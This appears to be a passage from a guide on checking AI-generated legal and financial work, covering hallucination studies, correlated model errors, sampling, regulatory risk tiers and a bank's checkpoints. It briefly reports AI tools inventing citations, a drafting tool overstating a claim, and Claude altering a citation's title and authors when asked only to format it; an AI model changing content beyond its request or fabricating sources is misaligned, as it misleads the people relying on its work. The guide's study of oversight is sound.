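A lawyer might check a chatbot's answer with the AI tool in a legal database. Such tools search for real sources before they write, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In the best-known measurement, published by Varun Magesh and colleagues in 2025, commercial tools of this kind hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), which recounts this result, also cites separate research that put the rate for general-purpose models at 58% or more. Vendors have had time to change their products since then, so these figures may not describe current tools.

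Newer studies test different things, so they can't show whether the tools have improved. Williams notes that methods in this field differ too much for anyone to compare the results. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US states' unemployment insurance laws to two commercial survey tools. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis's got 64%; answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws it should have found, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis's tool found 29% of the laws.

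STARA, a tool that some of the same researchers helped build, scored 83%. The researchers investigated its apparent errors and found that many were omissions in the answer key, which government attorneys had spent more than six months compiling. Its corrected score was 92%. The researchers did not recheck the commercial tools' answers, so those scores may be somewhat too low. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so they had to cut the background they gave it.

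An error rate also depends on whether one counts faulty answers or faulty claims. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli assembled eight systems from search methods and language models and reported on them in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (August 2026). The best system made at least one unsupported or false claim in 20% of its answers about the EU's data protection regulation, but only 1.5% of its individual claims were faulty, because the average answer contained about 18 claims. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 1.5% error rate to a lawyer who will get faulty answers 20% of the time. Changing only the search method raised the share of faulty answers from 20% to 36%.

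General chatbots have not improved steadily either. Liu and colleagues had eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model draft legal documents. About 25% of the early models' citations were false, compared with 1.2% for the best version from 2024 and 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures exclude real cases cited for the wrong point.

For these reasons, an AI research tool is useful for finding a case but poor for confirming what the court said in it. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted to taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The judgments needed to check them were in the same database.

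### How much must a person still check?

If a tool could flag its doubtful answers, a reviewer could concentrate on those. In a July 2026 preprint, Ahuja, an independent researcher, tried to measure how much work this would save. The preprint covers six financial services tasks: copying fields from fund documents, screening names against a list, checking a closing balance against a log of transactions, classifying clients under EU rules, summarising a filing, and comparing terms across four filings.

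Four models from different families did each task in three set-ups. In the plain set-up, the model just did the task. In the governed set-up, it also had to cite a passage for each answer, state its confidence, and decline to answer if the document gave no basis for one. The verified set-up added a second pass in which the model checked its output against the source and corrected it. Three runs of each of the 72 configurations produced 5,093 scored elements.

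To pass the demonstration test, a configuration had to get everything right once, on one case, and 57 of the 72 did. The production test required at least 99% accuracy across all cases and runs, and the same answer to the same input each time. At least 95% of the cited passages also had to occur in the source, and the stated confidence had to help separate right answers from wrong ones. Only 32 configurations passed the production test. Most of the 25 that passed only the demonstration failed on accuracy, but three failed only because their answers changed between runs, which a single demonstration cannot reveal.

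Ahuja then estimated the review burden, the share of output that a person must still inspect to keep the remaining errors within a limit. The limit here was 1% of elements. The reviewer starts with the answers that have the lowest stated confidence and stops at a threshold. Ahuja set the threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half, because an organisation can't know in advance which new answers will be wrong.

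| Set-up | Accuracy | Review burden | Configurations that stayed within the limit | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Governed | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Verified | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The 100% figure follows largely from the method. A plain tool provides no confidence levels, so the reviewer has no basis for choosing which outputs to check and must inspect them all, even in the field-copying task, where the plain tool made no errors.

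In Ahuja's paper, the governed set-up broke the error limit in three of 20 configurations and the verified set-up in four. These counts contradict Ahuja's claim that only the self-checking set-up broke the limit, and the difference is too small to show that either set-up is safer.

The further saving from 49% to 44% is also doubtful, because the smallest possible burden for the verified set-up, which Ahuja calculated with hindsight, was 47%. A reviewer who inspected 44% was therefore probably inspecting too little in some configurations. The verified set-up also took 2.3 times as long as the plain one. It was less accurate in 11 of the 15 comparisons where the two differed, though this could be chance. The share of cited passages that occurred in the source rose from 93% in the governed set-up to 95% in the verified one, but a text search can find the missing passages without a second pass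 by the model.

Other research gives little reason to rely on self-checking. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models' reasoning often got worse when they tried to correct it without outside feedback. A model that misreads a rule may well misread it again when it checks its own work.

The halved burden in the governed set-up depends on whether the tool's stated confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it doesn't, a randomly chosen right answer will have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one half the time. Ahuja's production test required 70%. The governed set-up averaged 63%, and for summaries of real filings the average was 52%, barely above chance. The bank's manager therefore shouldn't skip parts of an AI-written commentary because the tool was confident about them. Ahuja also scored summaries only on whether the cited passages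 occurred in the filing, so a summary that left out the fund's main risk could have got full marks.

The estimate appears to assume that a reviewer corrects every error in what she inspects. The plain tool got 3.8% of elements wrong, so a reviewer who read everything but missed more than about a quarter of the errors would leave more than 1% of elements wrong. Many people in the experiments on human reviewers missed more than that share.

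A second program recalculated the study's statistics by different methods, and another compared every number in the paper with the verified results. These checks passed even though one answer key was wrong. The key treated a client as meeting the size thresholds for a regulatory category when the client's figures fell below all of them. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Ahuja found the error only by investigating a result that looked implausible.

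The bank shouldn't plan its staffing around the 49%. It comes from a small study by one person, who also chose the pass marks, and four of the six tasks used artificial documents that were cleaner than real ones. But the method is easy to copy. The bank could run its classification model three times on the same calls, compare the answers with labels people made from the recordings, and calculate its own review burden.

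### Do different models make the same mistakes?

COSO's guidance, by Emett and colleagues, recommends a different automated check, which is to compare outputs "across independent models" to detect inconsistency, bias or drift. This would work well if the models were independent, but the evidence suggests that they often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Buying the second model from another vendor therefore helps less than one might expect.

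Recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean that they always failed together. Suppose two such models each get 8% of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong. The share that both get wrong is:

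0.08 × 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.048, or 4.8%

Of the first model's 80 errors, the second repeats about 48 and exposes only 32. A truly independent model would repeat about six.

When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can give different wrong answers, and comparing them then shows that at least one is wrong. Models may not often err differently, however. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

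Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, which is close to asking whether a source supports a claim. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost always have been right. The study counted an answer as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so the models' true accuracy may be a little higher.

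Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between the strongest models and smaller open ones, with a correlation of 0.07. But the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so as checkers they would object to many correct answers.

Comparing two models' output, as COSO suggests, is therefore more useful for finding errors than for approving work. If two models give a call different labels, at least one of them is wrong, and a person should listen to the call. If they agree, the bank has learned little. Emett and colleagues also mention comparing AI output with a deterministic benchmark algorithm, a conventional program that follows fixed rules. Where such a program exists, it is the better choice because it doesn't share a language model's errors of interpretation.

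### Dividing the work between software and people

Software should check every item against fixed rules before a person starts to review, and hold the document until someone has resolved each failure. People often skip such checks when there are many of them. At the bank, a program can confirm that the return and the board paragraph match the spreadsheet, recalculate the 12% fall, and hold back the paragraph if anyone has changed it since the manager approved it.

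A model can then look for claims that their sources don't support. It should show the passage it relied on for each claim, so that the reviewer can read it instead of trusting the model's verdict. A model that compares the board paragraph with the approved commentary might well flag the overstated claim about the app alerts. The reviewer should start with the flagged claims but also read the other material claims, since even GPT-5 with search missed about one in six planted errors. The writing tool may reread its own draft first, but the bank shouldn't record that as a check.

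People still have to decide what the correct answer is. At the bank, they have to define what counts as card fraud and make the reference labels the data team uses to test its models. A person should also check for omissions by starting from the source, because none of the experiments above tested whether a model can find what a summary leaves out.

To check the complaint labels, a second model can label every call and send the disagreements to a reviewer. She should also check some of the calls on which the models agree, because both may have made the same error. She should listen to the recordings, because both models will have worked from the same transcripts.

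## How much checking does a given consequence justify?

The bank can't afford to have someone listen to every recording. Like any organisation, it has to decide which outputs need a slow check against their sources, which need only a quick one, and which can go out unchecked. That decision depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and what the check costs.

### When does a check pay for itself?

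A check is worth doing if the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost:

error probability × catch rate × loss > cost of the check

Suppose 2% of the citations in an AI-assisted brief are false, a lawyer who opens each case catches 90% of the false ones, and a false citation costs the client and the firm £5,000 between them. For each citation, the check prevents an expected loss of £90:

0.02 × 0.90 × £5,000 = £90

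If the check takes ten minutes of a lawyer's time at £120 an hour, it costs £20 and is well worth doing. These figures are invented, and in practice the loss is the hardest one to estimate. It helps to turn the sum around and ask how large the loss would have to be:

£20 ÷ (0.02 × 0.90) = about £1,100

The firm then only has to decide whether a false citation costs more than £1,100, which is much easier than estimating the exact cost.

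The formula assumes that nobody else would catch the error in time and that false alarms cost nothing. If the checker often objects to correct citations, the time people spend resolving those objections should count toward the cost of checking.

The loss should include harm to the recipient and to third parties. The partner in Leiske paid a $2,500 fine, and a firm that counted only fines of that size would wrongly conclude that many checks aren't worth doing. In Lacey, the lawyers' clients also lost the chance to win the disputed point.

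The probability of error varies widely between tasks and tools. In the financial services experiment by Ahuja, the AI models were right 100% of the time when copying fields from fund documents, 98% when screening names, 89% when classifying clients and 80% when checking a closing balance against a log of transactions. On the closing balances, the two proprietary models scored 97% and 99%, while one of the open models scored 32%. An organisation therefore needs an error rate for its own tool and task.

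The same formula shows when a second checker is worth paying for. After the lawyer's check, 0.2% of the citations are still false. If a colleague would catch half of those, her check prevents an expected loss of £5 per citation, which doesn't justify its £20 cost. It would be worth doing if a false citation cost £50,000, because it would then prevent an expected loss of £50. She may miss the same errors as the lawyer, though, if they both look at the same evidence.

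### Check everything, or only a sample?

A brief with 40 citations, each with a 2% chance of being false, has a 55% chance of containing at least one false citation:

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 0.55

This assumes the errors are independent. They may cluster, because a tool that invents one case for an obscure point may invent three more. More briefs would then have no false citations and the rest would have more of them, but the average would still be 0.8 per brief.

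If one of the 40 citations is false, checking four at random would find it only 10% of the time. If five are false, the four checks would still miss all of them 57% of the time. The opposing lawyers may look up all 40. One false citation can discredit a filing, so somebody has to check every citation, which takes nearly seven hours at ten minutes each.

Sampling works much better for bulk data, where the question is usually how many items are wrong and a few errors do little harm. If 1% of a large set of labels were wrong, the chance of drawing 299 at random without finding an error would be just under 5%:

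0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495

A clean sample of 299 therefore supports the claim that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong, at 95% confidence. The claim depends on several assumptions:

- Every item had the same chance of selection. A sample of the 299 most recent calls, or the 299 shortest, doesn't count.
- The checker found every error in the sample. If she catches only 80% of errors, she needs 373 items without an apparent error to support the same claim.
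- The sample contained no errors at all. If she finds one, she needs a total of 473 items with no further errors. She should decide in advance whether to extend the sample, because people who keep sampling until they like the result can "prove" almost anything.
- The tool and the material stayed the same. A sample from March reveals little about April if the vendor updated the model in between.

If fewer than 1% of 50,000 labels are wrong, there could still be almost 500 errors. That may be acceptable if the labels are only used to calculate a total, but not if each one determines whether a customer gets a refund.

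### How do existing schemes grade checks?

Several regulators and professional bodies have tried to match the amount of checking to the risk. The clearest method is in the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft for drug companies. It combines two factors to assess the risk of an AI model. Model influence is how much the AI output contributes to an answer compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the effects of a wrong answer would be.

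The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In one, a company lets a model alone decide which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, an AI camera system checks the fill volume of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of vials from each batch, so the model's influence is low and the risk is medium.

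In this case, the separate measurement lowers the risk. A manager's signature on the camera's results would add no evidence, so it should not change the rating. The medium rating may still be a little too low because, although measuring a sample would probably reveal an underfilled batch, the manufacturer depends on the camera to find a single underfilled vial.

The guidance was apparently still a draft in mid-2026, when FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* listed only the January 2025 version. It doesn't cover AI that helps write a regulatory submission, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A company that uses AI to summarise a trial shouldn't count on this exemption where an error would matter most, because a summary that leaves out a side effect could well affect patient safety.

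Three US bank regulators revised their joint guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* grades models by materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much of the business relies on its output. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier, which supports judging the stakes of work by where it will be sent. However, the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, confirms the exclusion. It adds that the guidance is not enforceable and should matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

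The OCC filled part of this gap on 4 November, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the lowest of the four illustrative tiers covers AI that people control and that exposes no customer or financial data, while the highest covers AI that has significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that examiners may also consider whether an action is reversible and whether anyone can trace an output. The framework assigns no fixed controls to the tiers and creates no new requirements for banks.

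Rating risk by autonomy makes sense for an agent that moves money, but it can understate the risk of a writing tool. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quotes the OCC's example that a simple agent allowed to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model "limited to internal drafting assistance". The tool that changed "may reflect" to "because of" in the bank's board paragraph was doing this kind of drafting. The OCC also warns that a use approved for internal research may need more review before it becomes "decision-relevant". A bank that heeds this warning would review the tool again before using its text in board papers.

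COSO's guidance on generative AI is advisory and applies to any organisation. In it, Emett and colleagues recommend human review in proportion to the risk, from redoing all of the AI's work to sampling only the exceptions. Each organisation decides where a particular output belongs on this range.

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act is much more specific. It concerns systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Once the duty applies, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from this requirement where it is disproportionate under the law. The article doesn't cover briefs or board papers, but its requirement for separate verification is worth copying there, because a colleague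 who merely countersigns adds very little.

| Scheme | What calls for more checking | Does it cover AI-written text for a regulator, court or board? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft, 2025 | More influence on the answer; worse consequences | Not the drafting of submissions, unless it affects safety, quality or study results |
| Federal Reserve, OCC and a third agency, April 2026 | More business depending on the model; a more important purpose | No, if generative AI wrote it |
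| OCC framework, November 2026 | Worse or irreversible consequences; more autonomy; sensitive data | Yes, at banks the OCC supervises, as a guide for examiners |
| COSO, 2026 | Larger effect; faster spread; harder detection | Yes, as voluntary advice |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Use for remote biometric identification | No |

### A scale for deciding

A manager can't use any scheme in the table on its own to decide what to do with a particular board paper, but the schemes' factors can be combined into a simple scale. The scale should apply to each material claim instead of the whole document, because a 30-page report may contain only three claims that could do serious harm.

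Start with the worst realistic result if the claim is wrong and the recipient acts on it. If somebody would lose a few hours, start at level 1. If the recipient might make a poor decision but nobody would suffer lasting harm, start at level 2. If somebody could lose their health, a legal right or a large sum of money, start at level 3. Then adjust the level, keeping it between 1 and 4:

- Go up one level if the recipient could not easily undo its decision.
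- Go up one level if the recipient has no practical way to notice the error.
- Go down one level if other evidence supports the same conclusion and somebody has compared it with the AI output.

| Level | Check | Checker | Evidence kept | Who may release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read for sense and run any automatic checks | The author | The document | The author |
| 2 | Compare the main claims, or a small random sample, with the sources | A colleague who did not produce the output | Name, date, version and items checked | The team's manager |
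| 3 | Compare every material claim with its source, and search the source for omissions; for bulk data, check a random sample large enough to support the claim | Someone who knows the subject and did not produce the output | The supporting passage for each claim, or the sampled items and the results | A named person who has seen the completed record |
| 4 | Do the level 3 check, and have a second person redo the decisive part from the sources | Two qualified people who don't see each other's answers first | Both results and an explanation of any difference | A senior person, after both have confirmed |

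The insurer's sentence "No customer complained of mis-selling" stays at level 1 in a note for the complaints team. In the return to the regulator, it starts at level 3 because customers could miss out on redress, and rises to level 4 because the regulator doesn't have the letters. A citation in a brief normally stays at level 3, since the judge and the other side can look it up. If the other side has no lawyer, as in the Connecticut case, level 4 is safer because the judge may be the only person who could notice an error.

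Level 1 means deliberately leaving a step unverified. This is acceptable as long as the text stays in its original document, so a level 1 document should carry a label saying that nobody has checked it. Anyone who wants to paste the text into something more important then knows to set a new level.

The last adjustment is the easiest to misuse. The influence of an AI step depends on what the tool could have altered, regardless of the request. Anthropic's lawyers asked Claude only to format a citation, which seems like a task with little influence, but Claude changed the title and authors.

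Nobody has tested this scale, and reasonable people will disagree about where some claims belong. Someone who is not responsible for meeting the deadline should set the level, preferably before the work starts. Otherwise, people will be tempted to choose the level that fits the time left.

### Where should the checkpoints go?

A checkpoint is a defined point where work stops until someone has done and recorded a specified check. Most workflows with several AI steps need at least two.

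One check belongs early, before several documents depend on the same output. At the bank, the commentary, the board paragraph and the return all use the labels from step 3. If someone finds a labelling error before the analyst counts the calls, the data team only has to correct the labels, but a month later the bank would have to correct three documents and explain the error to the regulator and the board.

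The other check belongs after the last AI edit, because even a small edit can change the facts. It can be much narrower than the early check, since the checker needs to look only at what has changed. But it can't replace the early check, because it wouldn't reveal a wrong label.

After the last check, somebody should lock the document. The simplest way is to save a read-only copy and record its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Before sending the document, the person releasing it checks that its code matches the recorded one. If anyone changes the document after it is locked, even its formatting, it goes back to the last checkpoint.

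A required check only works if people can't bypass it, as they bypassed the reviews in the Mississippi and New Jersey judges' chambers. No one should be able, or at least allowed, to file or send work without the record of the last check.

### What if there is no time?

When work is urgent, it is usually better to cut the amount of material than to skip the check. A lawyer with 90 minutes can't read 40 cases at ten minutes each, but she can read eight. She can then file a shorter brief that cites only those eight, so the court receives less argument but all of it has been checked. Citing the eight without reading them would still leave a 15% chance that at least one is false.

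The same approach works for reports. A bank that can't verify its explanation for a fall in complaints before the board meets can report the fall and leave out the explanation. It can also ask for an extension, or mark a figure as provisional and say when the final one will arrive. Similarly, under the Federal Reserve guidance, a bank that urgently needs a model before it has finished validating it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

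In a court filing, marking a citation as unverified is a poor substitute for checking it. A judge can do very little with a case that "may not exist", and looking it up takes about a minute. Receiving the draft late doesn't excuse the person who signs it either. The local counsel in Delaware avoided a fine but had still broken the rules.

### Correcting an error after delivery

Some errors will get through, and a quick correction can prevent much of the harm if the recipient hasn't acted yet. The sender should therefore tell the recipient as soon as it confirms a material error, even before it knows the cause. The correction should identify the wrong statement and the conclusions that depend on it, and give the right statement if known.

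The sender then has to look for related errors. If one citation in a brief is false, the sender has to recheck all of them, because whatever let the first one through probably applied to the rest. If the error came from a shared output, such as the bank's labels, every document that used that output is suspect. A good log makes those documents easy to find.

A corrected version needs the same check as the original, and arguably a stricter one. The lawyers in Leiske filed a correction within a day that contained a new misrepresentation. They had enough time to reread the cases, but people who are embarrassed and in a hurry tend to fix only the errors someone has pointed out.

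When an error has affected customers, correcting the document is not enough. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC suggests that a bank identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person, and have someone independently verify that the remediation is complete. That last step is easy to forget, but the list of affected customers could itself leave people out.

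Emett and colleagues recommend recording the cause, severity and scope of each failure, along with who is responsible for the remedy. The cause matters because it determines which checkpoint to change. A useful explanation of the cause covers why the check that should have caught the error missed it, or why there was no check. "The AI hallucinated" is not enough, since the organisation already knew that AI tools do this.

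### The bank's checkpoints and their cost

The bank's claim about card-fraud complaints starts at level 2, because a wrong figure could lead the board or the regulator to a poor decision without lasting harm. Neither can see the calls, so it goes up to level 3. Suppose the bank receives 6,000 complaint calls a quarter, of which the model labelled 440 as card fraud and 5,560 as something else. The bank could set up four checkpoints, using invented but plausible times and rates of pay:

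| Checkpoint | What happens there | Who does it | Cost per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| After sorting (step 3) | Listens to 450 recordings and labels each without seeing the model's label | A complaints specialist outside the data team | 45 hours, £1,350 |
| At approval (step 6) | Compares every claim in the commentary with the spreadsheet or other evidence | The complaints manager | 30 minutes, £25 |
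| After shortening (step 7) | Compares the board paragraph with the approved commentary, before the company secretary locks it | The complaints manager, after a program has compared the figures | 6 minutes, £5 |
| Before submission (step 8) | Resolves any difference a program finds between the return and the checked spreadsheet | The regulatory reporting officer | 10 minutes, £5 |

The total is £1,385 a quarter, nearly all of it for listening. The first time, the specialist has to sample both quarters, so the total is £2,735. After that, she only needs to sample each new quarter. Either she or the manager can hold back both documents.

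Of the 450 recordings, the model put 300 under other subjects and labelled 100 as card fraud, and the phone system discarded 50 as wrong numbers. She also checks the transcription and translation steps by listening to the recordings.

If none of the 300 calls is about card fraud, the bank can be 95% confident that the model missed fewer than 56 fraud complaints, or 1% of 5,560. The reported fall was 60, so even this result would only just rule out missed complaints as the explanation for the whole fall. If she finds three fraud complaints among the 300, the best estimate is that the model missed 56, which would leave a fall of about four.

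To show that the model missed fewer than 20, she would have to listen to roughly 800 calls and find no fraud complaints among them. The bank might decide that this is too much work for one sentence in a board paper. Claiming less is often the easiest way to be accurate, so the bank could instead report that the number of calls labelled as card fraud fell from 500 to 440, and add that labelling errors might account for much of the difference.

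These checkpoints are worth their cost if false figures would do enough harm. Suppose the labels are seriously wrong in one quarter out of ten, and the checkpoints catch this 80% of the time:

£1,385 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80) = about £17,300

The bank could reasonably skip the checks only if it believed that misleading its board and its regulator would cost less than £17,300. An investigation, a corrected return and a few meetings with the regulator could easily cost more.

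### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Ahuja points out that the well-known studies of AI and productivity measured what people produced with the tools but not the effort of checking the results. One of those studies found that people finished professional writing tasks in 40% less time. For a task that used to take an hour, 24 minutes of checking would cancel that saving.

The time a tool saves after checking depends mainly on how much quicker it is to check an answer than to produce one. Labelling all 6,000 calls by hand would take the bank 600 hours at six minutes each. The specialist's sample takes 45 hours, so the bank keeps most of the saving. A fee copied from a fund document is also quick to check, since the checker only has to look at one line. With a legal argument, the tool may save only some typing if a lawyer has to read every case and repeat the research to look for missing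 ones, because she then does most of the work herself.

When checking a tool's output takes more time than the tool saves, the organisation shouldn't use the tool for that task. Skipping the check saves time only by risking errors that someone has to deal with later. Organisations may still be tempted to skip it, because they see the time saved every day but not the errors.

### Does a checkpoint become a formality?

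Many checks are recorded only by a tick in a box, which takes a second whether or not anyone has done the work, and people under pressure will tick it without doing the work. Sullivan & Cromwell's citation review may have been one of these checks.

It helps to ask the checker for something she can produce only by doing the check, or at least can't produce much faster without it. The specialist at the bank has to write down her own label for each call before she sees the model's. A lawyer can copy out the sentence in each judgment that supports the brief. She could ask a chatbot to find the sentences, and a text search would then confirm that they exist, but not that she understood them. No record completely solves this problem, so the bank should also plant a few known errors from time to time and see whether the checkers find them.

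Organisations should also remove checkpoints that achieve nothing. If a checkpoint has not stopped a document in two years, either the work reaching it is excellent or nobody is really checking. Organisations can find out which by planting errors in documents. Unnecessary checkpoints lead people to think that checkpoints don't matter, so it is probably better to have two that people take seriously than six that they don't.

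### Does it shift the blame to someone with no power?

A junior employee who has ten minutes to check a 50-page report, and no right to delay it, can't check much of it but can still be blamed for its errors later. Managers may like this arrangement because they can say that a person reviewed everything.

The bank regulators' documents contain a good test of whether reviewers can be effective. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, people need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change if they are to challenge a model effectively. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework similarly emphasises whether reviewers have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Practical ability includes having enough time, because a reviewer with an impossible deadline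 can't intervene even with formal authority.

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers have power by asking when one of them last held back a document and what happened to that person afterwards. If no reviewer has ever done so, or if it went badly for the one who did, their written authority means little in practice. A manager should be able to overrule a reviewer, since reviewers make mistakes too, but should have to write down the reason and sign it. The manager is then responsible for the release.

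Whoever set the checkpoint's deadline and decided how many people would do the work is responsible for the checkpoint. If the bank gives its specialist ten hours for a sample that needs 45, she should record that she listened to 100 calls and stop there. The manager who set the hours is then responsible for the gap in the record, and the reporting officer can see it before the return goes out.
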